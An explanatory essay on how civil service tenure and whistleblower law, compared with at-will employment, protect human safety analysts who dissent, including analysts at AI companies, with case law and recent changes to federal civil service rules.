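# Civil service tenure and at-will employment as protection for dissenting safety analysts

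## Two ways of employing people who find dangers

A safety analyst assesses the dangers of a product, programme or system for an employer, which then decides what to do about them. Government agencies employ safety analysts to review rockets, drugs and reactors, and AI companies employ them to test models before release. Most career employees of the US federal government have tenure, so an agency may remove them only for a stated and provable cause, after giving notice, and they may appeal. Most private employees in the United States, including those at AI companies, work at will, so either side may end the employment at any time for any lawful reason.

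The difference matters most when an analyst disagrees with her employer. Suppose she concludes that a system is unsafe, but her managers read her assessment, reject it and go ahead. She keeps objecting, and they dismiss her.

George Geary described a similar case to the Pennsylvania courts. He had sold steel tubing to the oil and gas industry for fourteen years as an at-will employee, and came to believe that his company had not adequately tested a new high-pressure casing and that it endangered anyone who used it. His superiors told him to "follow directions". He agreed, but kept objecting and took the matter to a vice-president. The company re-examined the casing, withdrew it from the market and discharged him without notice. In *Geary v. United States Steel Corp* (1974), the majority of the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania assumed that his account was true but still held that he had no claim.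 It thought the most likely explanation was that he had "made a nuisance of himself" and the company discharged him to keep internal order. Justice Roberts, dissenting, pointed out that the company could also have dismissed Geary for keeping quiet, because an employee owes his employer relevant information.

### Which dissent the law protects

Dissent is disagreement with a decision on technical or safety grounds, whether or not any law protects it. An analyst may dissent by writing a critical memo, appealing to someone above her manager, refusing to sign or take part, reporting to a regulator or Congress, or publishing. The narrower term "protected disclosure" means a report whose content and recipient meet a statute's tests, so that punishing the analyst for it is unlawful.

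Geary was a salesman, and the Pennsylvania judges remarked that the power of dismissal is more open to abuse when an employee must exercise expert judgement about product safety. Dr Grace Pierce, the plaintiff in the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), was such an employee. Also employed at will, she directed research on therapeutic drugs and set the procedures for testing their safety. She was the only physician on a team developing a liquid drug for diarrhoea in infants, children and the elderly. The formula contained saccharin, and the whole team at first thought it unsuitable for the American market. Then, apparently on a directive from the marketing division, everyone but Pierce decided to proceed, although a version with less saccharin was perhaps three months away. She objected by memo and declined to continue. Her supervisor took her off the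 project, and she resigned, expecting to be demoted.

The judges assumed in her favour that the dispute had ended her employment, but still ruled against her. They created an exception to the at-will rule, under which an employer may not discharge someone for refusing an act that would violate "a clear mandate of public policy". A court may find such a mandate in legislation, regulations, judicial decisions or sometimes a professional code. The case would have been "far different" if the Food and Drug Administration had rejected the formula and the company had insisted on human trials. But Pierce had called saccharin controversial rather than harmful, and the court saw only a difference of medical opinion. Justice Pashman argued in dissent that several codes of medical ethics, including the Declaration of Helsinki, supplied a clear mandate.

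The majority worried mainly that research would fall into chaos if a single doctor's conscience could decide whether a project continued. That is a good argument against giving an analyst a veto, but a weaker one for letting the employer dismiss her, since a company can overrule an analyst and still employ her. Pierce's case was harder than most because she had both criticised the work and stopped doing it.

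Federal employees have wider but still limited protection. The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* covers both formal and informal disclosures, so a memo or a conversation can qualify. It excludes communications about lawful policy decisions unless the employee reasonably believes they reveal a violation of law, serious mismanagement, waste or abuse, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An analyst who writes that she would have chosen a wider safety margin has probably stated a policy disagreement, but if she writes that a particular valve will fail at the planned temperature and injure the crew, she has probably made a protected disclosure. Her warning can be protected even if it turns out to be wrong. The rules of the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB, 2018), which hears federal civil servants' appeals, require only that a disinterested observer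 with the same facts could reasonably have reached her conclusion.

Refusing an order gets less protection than reporting a danger. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Initial Decision* (2022) in one whistleblower's appeal lists among protected acts the refusal of an order that would require the employee to break a law, rule or regulation. Refusing an order that is merely unwise does not qualify. Reports to Congress, an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), the agency that investigates retaliation against civil servants, have the strongest protection. An analyst may give those recipients material that the law keeps secret for reasons of defence or foreign affairs, but she would not be protected if she published it. Publishing ordinary findings can also bring trouble. The National Law Review reports that senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs accused scientists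 of breaking policy by publishing an article critical of the department without first obtaining approval.

### At-will employment

Employment in California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, is at will by default. Under the California Labor Code's *Section 2922* (2024), either party may end a job with no specified term "on notice to the other". McDonald (2017), a lawyer writing for employers, explains that this spares them the heavy burden of proving to a jury, after every dismissal, that they had "cause", which in California law means a fair and honest reason, regulated by good faith. The *Geary* majority was similarly concerned that the constant threat of lawsuits would make employers timid in judging their staff.

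Courts have made exceptions to at-will employment, but unevenly. By 1980 the Supreme Court of New Jersey could cite states that allowed suits by people dismissed for serving on a jury or claiming workers' compensation, and a California ruling for an employee who said he was fired for refusing to join an illegal price-fixing scheme. An Alabama court had rejected the claim of a woman who alleged that a hospital fired her for refusing to falsify medical records. In *Campbell v. Eli Lilly & Co*, the Indiana Supreme Court declined, over a justice's dissent, to review the case of a man who said the company had fired him for telling his superiors about the dangerous and lethal effects of drugs under research. A lower court had rejected his claim solely on the at-will doctrine.

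These decisions are old, and legislatures have since passed many whistleblower statutes for particular industries and hazards, but the default has not changed. A private-sector analyst still has to find a specific law that covers her, her employer and the kind of report she made.

### How civil servants got tenure

Federal employment once worked in much the same way. Under the spoils system, the winning party handed out government jobs and took them back from its opponents. The turning point was the assassination of President James Garfield by a man whom his administration had refused a post (Maffucci, 2026, *Celebrating 143 years of the merit-based civil service*). The Pendleton Act of 1883 followed. It introduced competitive examinations for hiring and barred dismissal for refusing to contribute to a political fund, but it contained no general rule on removals. The Supreme Court noted in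 *Bush v. Lucas* (1983, reproduced on FindLaw) that a House proposal to allow removal only for cause had failed. President William McKinley imposed such a rule by executive order in 1897, but employees could not enforce it in court.

Congress passed the Lloyd-La Follette Act in 1912 in response to two grievances. Presidents Theodore Roosevelt and William Taft had forbidden civil servants to communicate directly with Congress without their supervisors' permission, on pain of dismissal, and Senator Robert La Follette had been collecting stories of abuse. In one, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *What is Due Process in Federal Civil Service Employment?* (2015), superiors fired an efficient, newly promoted employee for telling the press about working conditions that had already killed four people. The Act barred removal "except for such cause as will promote the efficiency of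 said service", required written reasons and a chance to answer them, and guaranteed civil servants the right to give information to Congress.

The Act did not appoint anyone to check the cause or give employees a right to a hearing. The Civil Service Commission, which then oversaw the merit system, announced in 1937 that neither it nor the courts would judge whether a manager's reasons were good enough. Veterans gained the right to appeal to the Commission in 1944, and in 1948 Congress required agencies to follow the Commission's decisions. Other employees depended on their agency's own policy. A 1953 Senate study found that the Atomic Energy Commission and the Central Intelligence Agency always granted a hearing before punishing an employee, while the Department of Agriculture denied one before removal. Oddly, the agencies with the most serious security responsibilities seemed the most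 inclined to protect their staff. In 1962 President John Kennedy extended the veterans' right of appeal to the whole competitive service.

The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 created the present system. *A Look Back on the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978* (Boyd, 2022) names the Watergate scandal as its immediate catalyst. The Act created the MSPB to decide appeals and the OSC to investigate prohibited treatment of employees. It also prohibited retaliation for whistleblowing, a protection that the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 (WPA) later strengthened.

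The Constitution also protects employees whom the government may remove only for cause. They have a property interest in their jobs, and the Supreme Court held in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985) that a public employer must state its charges and let the employee respond before taking that property. Congress can abolish the requirement of cause, but it cannot eliminate these procedures while the requirement remains.

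Agencies can still dismiss tenured employees. According to the Merit Systems Protection Board, agencies discharged more than 77,000 full-time permanent employees for conduct or performance between 2000 and 2014, some of them still on probation. New employees do not have tenure until they complete a qualifying period, and the law excludes posts that influence policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) describes how the government is now enlarging that category through the schedule of the same name.

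### Cause rules and anti-retaliation rules

This history involves two kinds of legal rule. A cause rule makes the employer justify every dismissal. The analyst need not show why her managers wanted her gone; if they accuse her of missing deadlines, they must prove that she missed them. An anti-retaliation rule lets the employer dismiss her without justification but forbids particular reasons for doing so. The analyst must first show that she did something the law protects and that it contributed to her dismissal. If she wrote a memo that the statute does not protect, she loses, even if everyone agrees that she was dismissed for writing it.

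Federal employees have traditionally had both tenure and protection against retaliation. Private employees have at most the second, unless a contract or union agreement gives them more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds anti-retaliation rules for AI workers but leaves at-will employment in place. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do the same.

The federal anti-retaliation rule covers more kinds of action than the cause rule. Both cover removals, demotions, pay cuts and longer suspensions, but only the anti-retaliation rule covers reassignments, poor appraisals and significant changes of duties. A civil servant in Pierce's position, taken off a project but kept on full pay, would have had to rely on the anti-retaliation rule.

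The outcome of an anti-retaliation case depends mostly on two standards of proof, and a case summarised by the Merit Systems Protection Board illustrates both. An airport security screener told a senior manager that his immediate supervisor was endangering aviation safety. The supervisor learned of this the same day and, within days, reported the screener for inattention. The agency then removed the screener.

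The screener first had to show that his disclosure was a contributing factor in his removal, meaning that it played some part. It was enough to show that the supervisor knew of the disclosure and acted soon afterwards. He did not have to show that it was the main reason, or disprove the charge of inattention. The agency then had to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have removed him anyway. That standard requires the judge to firmly believe the claim, not merely find it likely. The MSPB found that the agency had not removed other employees who committed similar offences but had made no disclosures, and it ordered the agency to cancel the removal. If the agency had shown that it routinely removed screeners for the same lapse, it might have won even though the disclosure had played a part.

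The Merit Systems Protection Board's procedure shows how far the two kinds of rule differ. When an employee takes a removal to the Office of Special Counsel first and then appeals to the Board on retaliation alone, the agency does not have to prove its charges. The Board may weigh the strength of the agency's evidence, but only to decide whether the agency would have removed the employee without the disclosure.

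Congress has given some private employees the same two standards. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) concerned a research strategist who had to certify that his reports on mortgage-backed securities were independent. He told his supervisor that the trading desk was pressing him to skew them, and the bank dismissed him soon afterwards, despite a recent strong review. The justices held unanimously that such an employee need not prove a hostile motive. The test is whether the employer would have done the same to an otherwise identical employee who had reported nothing. On this point, a private analyst in a covered industry is as well protected as a civil servant, but if her report does not qualify, no rule requires her employer to have cause for dismissing her.

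### What evidence could show that protection works

Statutes and judgments establish what legal claims an analyst can bring, but not whether she would know about them, could afford to pursue them, or would win while the danger could still be avoided.

Complaint records are more direct evidence, because they show how many people used a remedy and how they fared. A study cited in *Bush v. Lucas* found that federal employees contested about a quarter of the serious penalties against them, and that in 1970 the Civil Service Commission ruled for 24% of those who appealed against removal and 47% of those who appealed against demotion. A low success rate might mean that agencies mostly had good grounds, or that good claims failed. These records also omit people who decided to say nothing. Surveys can reach those people, but they rely on people's own accounts of what they saw and why they kept quiet.

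Formal models and natural experiments can both help determine whether job security causes analysts to change what they report. Formal models use assumptions about what analysts and managers want to work out when security would produce franker advice and when it would protect poor work, so their conclusions are only as good as those assumptions. Natural experiments compare people whose job protection changed because of a new law with similar people whose protection stayed the same. They test the effect directly, but often on workers whose jobs are very different from safety analysis.

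Individual cases show who warned whom, who knew, and what the employer did next. The engineer in *Bush v. Lucas* had told reporters that his NASA centre was wasting public money. The agency began proceedings to remove him in August 1975, then demoted him by two grades. He lost his first appeal but won the second in July 1978, which restored his rank and gave him $30,000 in back pay. He won on free-speech grounds, which a private employee cannot raise against a company, but he did so through the appeal system that came with tenure. His complaint was about waste, so the case does not show whether the agency would have heeded a warning of danger in those three years. In Geary's case, the courts dismissed the suit on the pleadings, so no trial established why the company withdrew the casing or why it fired him.

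## What federal law gives a dissenting analyst

An agency can dismiss a tenured analyst under either of two chapters of *Title 5* of the U.S. Code, which governs the civil service. Chapter 75 covers misconduct and other causes, and chapter 43 covers poor performance. Neither mentions dissent. Suppose an engineer warns that a valve will fail and injure a crew, and she keeps raising the subject in meetings after her managers overrule her. If her supervisor wants to remove her, he will probably accuse her of disobeying instructions, going over his head or missing deadlines, rather than cite her dissent. The chapter he uses determines what the agency has to prove.

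### Removal for cause under chapter 75

The agency must first give the engineer at least 30 days' written notice with its specific reasons. It can shorten the notice only if it has reasonable cause to believe she committed a crime punishable by imprisonment. She has at least seven days to answer, orally and in writing, and may submit affidavits and bring a lawyer. The agency must then issue a written decision with specific reasons. Demotions, pay cuts and suspensions of more than 14 days require the same steps.

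The agency may act only for "such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", wording that dates from 1912. The MSPB requires a connection between the employee's conduct and the agency's work, but many kinds of conduct meet that test. Refusing a lawful instruction usually counts as cause, even if the instruction is mistaken. If the supervisor tells the engineer to stop emailing the contractor about the valve and she sends one more email, the agency can prove a charge against her. Her best defence is then that the email was a protected disclosure under whistleblower law.

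Under the MSPB's rules, she normally has 30 days to appeal and a right to a hearing. The U.S. Code requires the agency to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that its account is more likely true than not. Even then, the agency loses if she shows that its decision was based on retaliation or another prohibited practice, that it was otherwise unlawful, or that a procedural error by the agency probably changed the result.

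An administrative judge usually decides the appeal first, and either side then has 30 days to ask the full Board to review the decision. If the engineer won, the agency must normally take her back in the meantime. If it decides that her presence would be "unduly disruptive", it may keep her away but must still pay her. This protects her income better than it protects the crew, because she cannot follow what happens to the valve from home.

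The MSPB can also reduce a penalty after an agency has proved its charge. Since *Douglas v. Veterans Administration* (1981), it has weighed 12 factors, including the seriousness of the offence, the employee's record, the penalties others received for similar conduct, and whether a lighter penalty would be enough. For one disobedient email after fifteen years of good service, it might replace removal with a suspension. *Trump wants to scrap a key framework for federal employee discipline* (Wagner, 2026) reports that officials now consider the factors too restrictive and "mechanistic", while practitioners disagree. In *Promoting Employee Accountability* (2026), the MSPB and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, jointly propose that the MSPB consider the "totality of the circumstances" instead.

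Chapter 75 does not apply to reductions in force, in which an agency abolishes positions, or to removals by OPM of people it finds unsuitable for federal employment. In 2026, OPM extended its power to make such removals to cover serious misconduct on the job.

### Removal for poor performance under chapter 43

Chapter 43 lets an agency remove an employee whose work is unacceptable in just one "critical element" of her job. The agency must have told her in advance what the critical elements were and what standard she had to meet, and the U.S. Code requires standards to be as objective as feasible. Objective standards are easier to write for processing claims than for work that consists of judgement. An analyst may be required to produce sound and timely assessments, and the manager who rejected her assessments may also decide whether they were sound.

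Before removing an employee after a bad appraisal, the agency must warn and counsel her, the MSPB explains, and then give her a reasonable opportunity to improve. If it still finds her work unacceptable, it must give her 30 days' notice that identifies specific failures and the critical element each one concerns. It can extend the notice by up to 30 days under its own rules. She may answer with a representative's help, though the chapter sets no minimum time for her reply. The agency must decide within 30 days after the notice period ends. Unless the head of the agency proposed the removal, someone senior to the proposing official must agree to it. The agency can base its decision only on failures in the year before the notice. If she improves enough to keep her job and her work stays acceptable for a year from the notice, the agency must delete the criticism from its records.

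She can appeal to the MSPB, but the agency needs only substantial evidence, meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept its conclusion even if others would not. A judge could think the engineer's assessments were good and still have to uphold her removal. The Board also cannot substitute a lighter penalty in these cases. An agency may instead use chapter 75 for poor performance. It then need not offer time to improve, but it must meet a higher standard of proof and defend the penalty.

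Until 2021, an agency using chapter 43 did not have to justify starting the improvement period. A supervisor who wanted to remove a competent analyst could therefore announce that she needed to improve, watch her closely for a month or two and record every slip. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears most appeals from the MSPB, closed this gap in *Santos v. NASA* (2021), a case about a NASA engineer. It held that the agency must also prove that the employee's work was unacceptable before the period began. DCPAS's *Performance-Based Actions* (2024), training material from the Defense Department's civilian personnel service, includes the ruling in its account of what managers must prove.

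### When a danger is "substantial and specific"

The WPA also lets the engineer argue that, even if she did something wrong, the agency acted because of what she disclosed. The U.S. Code protects the disclosure of information that she reasonably believes is evidence of a violation of a law, rule or regulation, an abuse of authority, gross mismanagement of a programme, gross waste of its money, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The agency may not threaten her, order a psychiatric examination or withhold a promotion because of such a disclosure.

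If a regulation sets the safety margin for the valve, she can report a violation. Often no rule covers the hazard, and she must rely on the danger category instead. The leading case on its meaning concerns Teresa Chambers, the chief of the United States Park Police, which patrols parkland and monuments in and around Washington. In November 2003 she told a *Washington Post* reporter that her force had too little money and too few officers to protect the public. She also raised the issue with a congressional staffer. The agency put her on leave three days after the article appeared and removed her the following July.

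The Merit Systems Protection Board at first ruled that none of what Chambers said was protected. It treated the dispute as a policy disagreement, in which her statements would be protected only if the policy's legitimacy was "not debatable among reasonable people". The Federal Circuit rejected that approach in *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2008) because the Board had taken the test from cases on gross mismanagement, and it did not apply to disclosures about dangers. An analyst's disclosure is therefore judged on the danger it describes, and she does not have to show that her managers' decision was indefensible.

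The court listed three factors. The first is how likely the harm is. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify. The second is when the harm may occur, and a harm expected soon counts for more than one in the distant future. These two factors help determine whether the danger is specific. The third, the nature of the harm, helps determine whether the danger is substantial.

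In *Chambers v. DOI* (2010), the Federal Circuit applied these factors to each of Chambers's statements separately. She had said that accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which now often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court held that the WPA protected this statement because it named a serious harm that had already happened and gave its cause. The WPA did not protect her remark that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year. Chambers argued that the figure was part of her overall warning that a lack of money was endangering the public, but the court found that the figure alone disclosed no danger and upheld the charge that she had improperly revealed budget deliberations. An analyst who explains a hazard and its budgetary causes in the same interview may therefore have protection for only part of what she says.

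A disclosure can be protected before any harm has happened. The court cited a body-armour designer who reported that real anti-personnel mines were far more powerful than the threat he had been told to design against, and that soldiers relying on the armour could be killed or maimed. The MSPB held that his disclosure was protected. In another case, an employee of an agency that transported nuclear weapons objected to a plan to hand safety management to people without suitable training. Her account of the risks was detailed enough for her case to proceed, though the ruling did not decide whether she was right.

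Both employees could describe how people would get hurt. An analyst who estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe some years away has a weaker claim, although such estimates are routine in some areas of safety work. The severity of the harm counts in her favour, but the court did not hold that it could make up for a low probability. Analysts at AI companies could face the same difficulty, because the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act uses the same "substantial and specific" wording.

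### Disagreement about policy

In 2012 Congress amended the Whistleblower Protection Act to exclude policy disagreements unless they reveal a violation, a danger or another listed wrong. A disclosure already had to concern one of those wrongs to qualify, so the exclusion appears to remove very little that the law would otherwise protect. The Federal Circuit had held in 2008 that a safety warning does not lose protection merely because it involves a policy decision.

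A tactful analyst is more likely than a blunt one to go unprotected, because she may write only that she would prefer a redesigned valve and leave out the test results that show a specific danger.

In 2012 Congress also made it easier to challenge the officials who made the decision. The Federal Circuit had said in 1999 that courts should presume officials perform their duties properly unless there is "irrefragable proof" otherwise, a standard almost no evidence could meet. The Whistleblower Protection Act now allows an employee to rebut any such presumption with substantial evidence.

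### Warnings that are part of the job

For some years, safety analysts had less protection than most other employees who reported a danger, because reporting dangers is part of an analyst's normal work.

A dissenting analyst usually cannot rely on the Constitution. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), Richard Ceballos, a prosecutor in Los Angeles, concluded that a sworn statement police had used to obtain a search warrant contained serious misrepresentations. He wrote a memo recommending that his office drop the case. His superiors went ahead with it, and he alleged that they then reassigned him, transferred him to another courthouse and denied him a promotion. The Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four, holding that public employees who make statements as part of their official duties are not speaking as citizens, so the First Amendment does not protect those statements from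 discipline. Oddly, this means an analyst who is disciplined for a memo she was paid to write has no First Amendment claim, though she may have one if she takes the same concern to reporters, as the engineer in *Bush v. Lucas* did.

The majority pointed to whistleblower statutes as a safeguard, but the federal statute had a similar gap at the time. In *Willis v. Department of Agriculture* (1998), a conservation officer had reported that many farms were not complying with their conservation plans. The Federal Circuit held that he had made no protected disclosure, because reporting such findings was his everyday job.

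Congress changed this in 2012 and 2017. Under the 2012 amendments, an agency could no longer defeat a claim merely by showing that the employee made the disclosure in the normal course of her duties. But she had to prove that the agency had acted "in reprisal" for the disclosure, which is harder than proving that it was a contributing factor in the agency's action. In 2017 Congress limited this extra requirement to employees whose principal job is "to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing". Other employees now have to prove only that the disclosure was a contributing factor, even if their job required them to make it.

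Whether the heavier burden applies to a safety analyst depends on what she looks for. An internal investigator who examines misconduct by officials clearly bears it, and an inspector who checks whether an agency obeys its own safety rules might. An engineer who calculates when a valve will crack is looking for a hazard, which may exist even if no one has done anything wrong. The 2017 wording suggests she needs to meet only the ordinary test.

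The 2012 amendments removed several other obstacles. The law now protects a disclosure even if the employee made it to her own supervisor, told the person responsible for the problem, repeated something already known, spoke instead of writing, or had a selfish motive. The rule about supervisors may matter most to analysts, who usually tell a supervisor first.

A separate provision of the 2012 law protects employees who report censorship, which it defines as any effort to "distort, misrepresent, or suppress research, analysis, or technical information". The employee must reasonably believe that the censorship is causing, or will cause, a violation of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, an abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger. If the engineer's managers delete her test results from a report that the launch director will use, she can plausibly claim that the deletion endangers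 the crew. She probably cannot use this provision if they delete a finding that is embarrassing but harmless.

### Confidential material

An analyst's evidence often comes from documents that her agency wants to keep private. The WPA does not protect a public disclosure if it reveals classified information or is "specifically prohibited by law". The Supreme Court decided what "law" means here in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015).

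Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration briefed its marshals about a possible hijacking plot, and soon afterwards it cancelled their overnight missions from Las Vegas to save money on hotels. MacLean thought this was dangerous and possibly illegal. He complained to a supervisor and to the inspector general's office without success, then told a reporter. After the story appeared and members of Congress criticised the decision, the agency reversed it within a day. It later discovered that MacLean was the source and fired him because its regulations forbade disclosing sensitive security information.

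The government argued that a disclosure forbidden by regulation was prohibited by law. The Court disagreed by seven votes to two. Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same statute, so the Court concluded that it meant to exclude regulations when it wrote only "law". The Court also found that the statute authorising the agency's regulations did not itself prohibit the disclosure. If the government had won, any agency could have removed protection from its own employees by declaring their subject confidential. The Court acknowledged the risk that employees might publish information useful to terrorists, but left it to Congress or the President to address.

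The decision does not help an analyst who publishes classified evidence. She can give it to an inspector general or the OSC, but to Congress only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources or methods. Every federal nondisclosure agreement must contain a statement that whistleblower rights override it, and an agency commits a prohibited practice by enforcing an agreement that bars reports of wrongdoing to Congress, the OSC or an inspector general.

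### From the Office of Special Counsel to the courts

If the agency removes the engineer after her warning, she can appeal directly to the MSPB under chapter 75 and raise retaliation there, or she can complain to the OSC first. The direct appeal has a large advantage because the agency must still prove its charges. If the agency instead reassigns her, gives her a bad appraisal or changes her duties, she has no direct appeal and must begin with the OSC.

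The U.S. Code lets the OSC investigate, ask the MSPB to suspend or reverse the agency's action, and seek discipline for the officials responsible. The OSC has 240 days to decide whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that a prohibited practice occurred. The employee can bring her own case to the MSPB, called an individual right of action, once 120 days have passed or within 60 days of learning that the OSC has closed its investigation. The MSPB may not hold the OSC's decision to close the file against her. She can also ask the MSPB to suspend the agency's action in the meantime, and if it finds a suspension appropriate, it must grant one within ten working days.

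The analyst must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that she made a protected disclosure and that it contributed to the agency's action (MSPB, 2015). If she succeeds, the agency has to meet the clear and convincing standard, as in the airport screener's case. Since 2012 the Board has had to decide her part of the case before considering the agency's defence. Previously it could assume that she had made a protected disclosure and accept the defence without ruling on whether her warning qualified.

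To assess the defence, MSPB judges use three factors from the Federal Circuit's decision in *Carr v. Social Security Administration* (1999):

- the strength of the agency's evidence for its action
- the existence and strength of any motive to retaliate among the officials involved
- how the agency treated similar employees who were not whistleblowers

The last factor can be hard to apply to a specialist. An airport screener has thousands of colleagues who may have committed the same lapse, but the only engineer responsible for a particular valve may have no comparable colleague. The judge then has to rely mainly on the other two factors.

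Chambers's case shows how uncertain the result can be. After the Federal Circuit's 2010 decision, three charges against her remained: revealing the budget figure, failing to carry out a supervisor's instructions, and failing to follow the chain of command. The last two concerned incidents between March and September 2003, which the agency had not acted on until she spoke to the reporter and the staffer. The Board's chairman had concluded in 2009 that the agency would have removed her anyway. When the MSPB reconsidered the question in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), it had two new members. The Board found that the agency had not met the clear and convincing standard and ordered her reinstated, seven years after the agency had put her on leave.

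An employee who wins can recover her position, back pay, medical costs, compensatory damages and lawyers' fees. If the agency opened or extended an investigation of her in retaliation, she can recover the cost of dealing with that too. But the law sets no deadline for the Board's final decision, requiring only that the Board make it "as soon as practicable".

If she loses, she has 60 days to appeal to the Federal Circuit or, in a whistleblower case, to a regional court of appeals. Under the U.S. Code's *Judicial review of decisions of the Merit Systems Protection Board*, the Federal Circuit may overturn a decision that is arbitrary, unlawful, reached by improper procedure or unsupported by substantial evidence. It decides questions of law for itself, which is how Chambers won her two rulings on what counts as a danger. It rarely overturns findings of fact, such as whether a supervisor was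 angry about a memo.

### Who falls outside

Employees can lack tenure and still have whistleblower protection, and some people who assess dangers for the government have neither.

| Group | Tenure under chapters 75 and 43 | Protection under the WPA |
|---|---|---|
| New employees on probation | Generally no | Yes |
| Non-veterans in their first two years in the excepted service | Generally no | Yes |
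| Career senior executives | A separate version | Yes |
| Holders of posts classed as policy-influencing | No | No |
| Staff of the CIA, FBI, NSA and other intelligence agencies | Mostly no | No, but separate rules apply |
| Employees of contractors | No | No, but a separate statute applies |

The excepted service consists of posts that agencies fill outside the normal competitive process, including many specialist ones. The U.S. Code generally gives these employees full appeal rights under chapter 75 after two years of continuous service in the same or similar positions, or one year for eligible veterans. A term appointee who serves long enough can have those rights, but they protect her only until her term ends. Letting the appointment lapse is not a removal, so the agency does not have to show cause. To challenge that decision, she would have to prove that the agency declined to renew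 her because of a protected disclosure.

Probationers are in a similar position. Since an OPM rule took effect in September 2026 (OPM, 2026), dismissed probationers have had only a limited appeal to OPM, but they can still take a retaliation claim to the OSC and the MSPB. Their position is roughly that of AI workers under SB 53.

Career senior executives have notice and appeal rights, but an agency may remove them for refusing a reassignment. If a safety chief's warnings became unwelcome, her agency could therefore order her to move to another city and fire her if she declined. The agency would not need to accuse her of misconduct, though she could challenge the order as retaliation.

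The Congressional Research Service explains that these statutes give neither form of protection to posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". The government is now placing career employees in that category through Schedule Policy/Career. Intelligence staff have separate whistleblower rules that rely mainly on inspectors general and internal review.

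Section 4712 of title 41 of the U.S. Code protects contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or violations of law and serious waste or mismanagement connected with a federal contract or grant. The report must go to a recipient listed in the statute, which includes Congress, inspectors general, and managers at the company responsible for investigating misconduct, but not the press. An employee who suffers retaliation complains to the agency's inspector general. If the agency denies relief or takes too long, she can sue the company before a jury, which a civil servant with an MSPB case normally cannot do. The burdens of proof are the same as under the WPA.

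Section 4712 could already cover some analysts at AI companies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that the WPA covers only government employees and that private-sector laws generally apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing. But a company that sells its models to a federal agency is a contractor, so section 4712 may protect its analysts if they report a danger, even when no law has been broken. Their claim would be strongest if the danger concerned the system the government had bought.

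## How tenure and independent appeal can be withdrawn

Congress has not repealed any of these protections, but since January 2025 the government has dismissed or reclassified thousands of employees without applying them. It has moved posts into a category that the statutes exclude, dismissed people before they acquired tenure, and argued that the Constitution overrides the statutes. The president has also gained control of the MSPB, which hears many of the resulting appeals.

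### From Schedule F to Schedule Policy/Career

The statutes on removal and retaliation both exclude posts of a "policy-determining" or "policy-making" character. Presidents long used this exclusion for political appointees, who normally leave with the president who chose them. In October 2020 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to apply it to career employees too, in a new category called Schedule F. Few agencies sent OPM their lists of posts for the category, and President Joe Biden revoked the order in 2021.

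In 2024 OPM tried to make the idea harder to revive by adopting regulations that guaranteed an appeal to the MSPB for any employee whose agency reclassified them against their will. Trump restored his order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and renamed the category Schedule Policy/Career. OPM then repealed the guarantee in a final rule of 6 February 2026.

Under the new system, the president decides which posts to move. An agency head petitions OPM's director with a written explanation, the director makes a recommendation, and the president issues an executive order. The Congressional Research Service explains that this makes the transfers harder to challenge. Courts can strike down an agency's decision as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a federal appeals court once did so when OPM reclassified posts without adequate reasons. But the president is not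 an agency under that Act, so employees may be unable to challenge his order in the same way, though they could still challenge what agencies do to carry it out.

Neither the statutes nor the final rule defines a policy-making post. According to the Congressional Research Service, the phrase covers more jobs under Trump's order and OPM's instructions than it did under earlier administrations. It now includes jobs that involve "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with proposed regulations, guidance, executive orders" and similar unpublished proposals. An engineer who comments on a draft safety standard for valves does this kind of work.

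### What a reclassified analyst loses

If the president puts the engineer's post on the list, she loses two kinds of protection, because the exclusion appears in two separate parts of Title 5. Chapter 75 no longer requires her agency to have cause to remove her, and she cannot appeal to the MSPB. She also falls outside the law against prohibited personnel practices, so the OSC cannot investigate a complaint of retaliation by the agency, and she has no individual right of action. Chapter 43, on poor performance, does not itself exclude policy posts, but it allows OPM to exclude them, which OPM did in the February rule.

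This leaves her worse off than a probationary employee, who lacks tenure but can still bring a retaliation claim. She also has less formal protection than an AI company employee covered by SB 53.

The analyst still has some protection, because Trump's order tells agencies to write their own rules against the practices that the statute prohibits, including retaliation against whistleblowers. But the agency that dismissed her would investigate and judge her complaint. She could also sue for discrimination or for a violation of her constitutional rights, although after *Garcetti* the First Amendment does not cover a warning she wrote as part of her job.

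She may also lose her severance pay. The order that carried out the first transfers, the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, denies it to an employee whose agency gives poor performance or misconduct as the reason in its written notice. Since she cannot appeal to the MSPB, she could lose both her job and her severance over an accusation that no independent judge has tested.

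Trump's 2025 order also allows agencies to remove policy staff who fail to "faithfully implement administration policies to the best of their ability". An engineer who reports that a valve will fail has not refused to implement any policy. If an official still treated her report as obstruction, she could not appeal that judgment to an outside body.

### Which analysts the June 2026 order moved

Trump signed the order on 3 June 2026 and gave agencies seven days to notify the employees concerned. Its 229-page appendix lists the positions. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, built a dataset from the appendix and counted more than 4,800 positions in 54 major agencies. Several people can hold the same position, and OPM's director put the number of employees at about 8,000. The administration had originally estimated 50,000.

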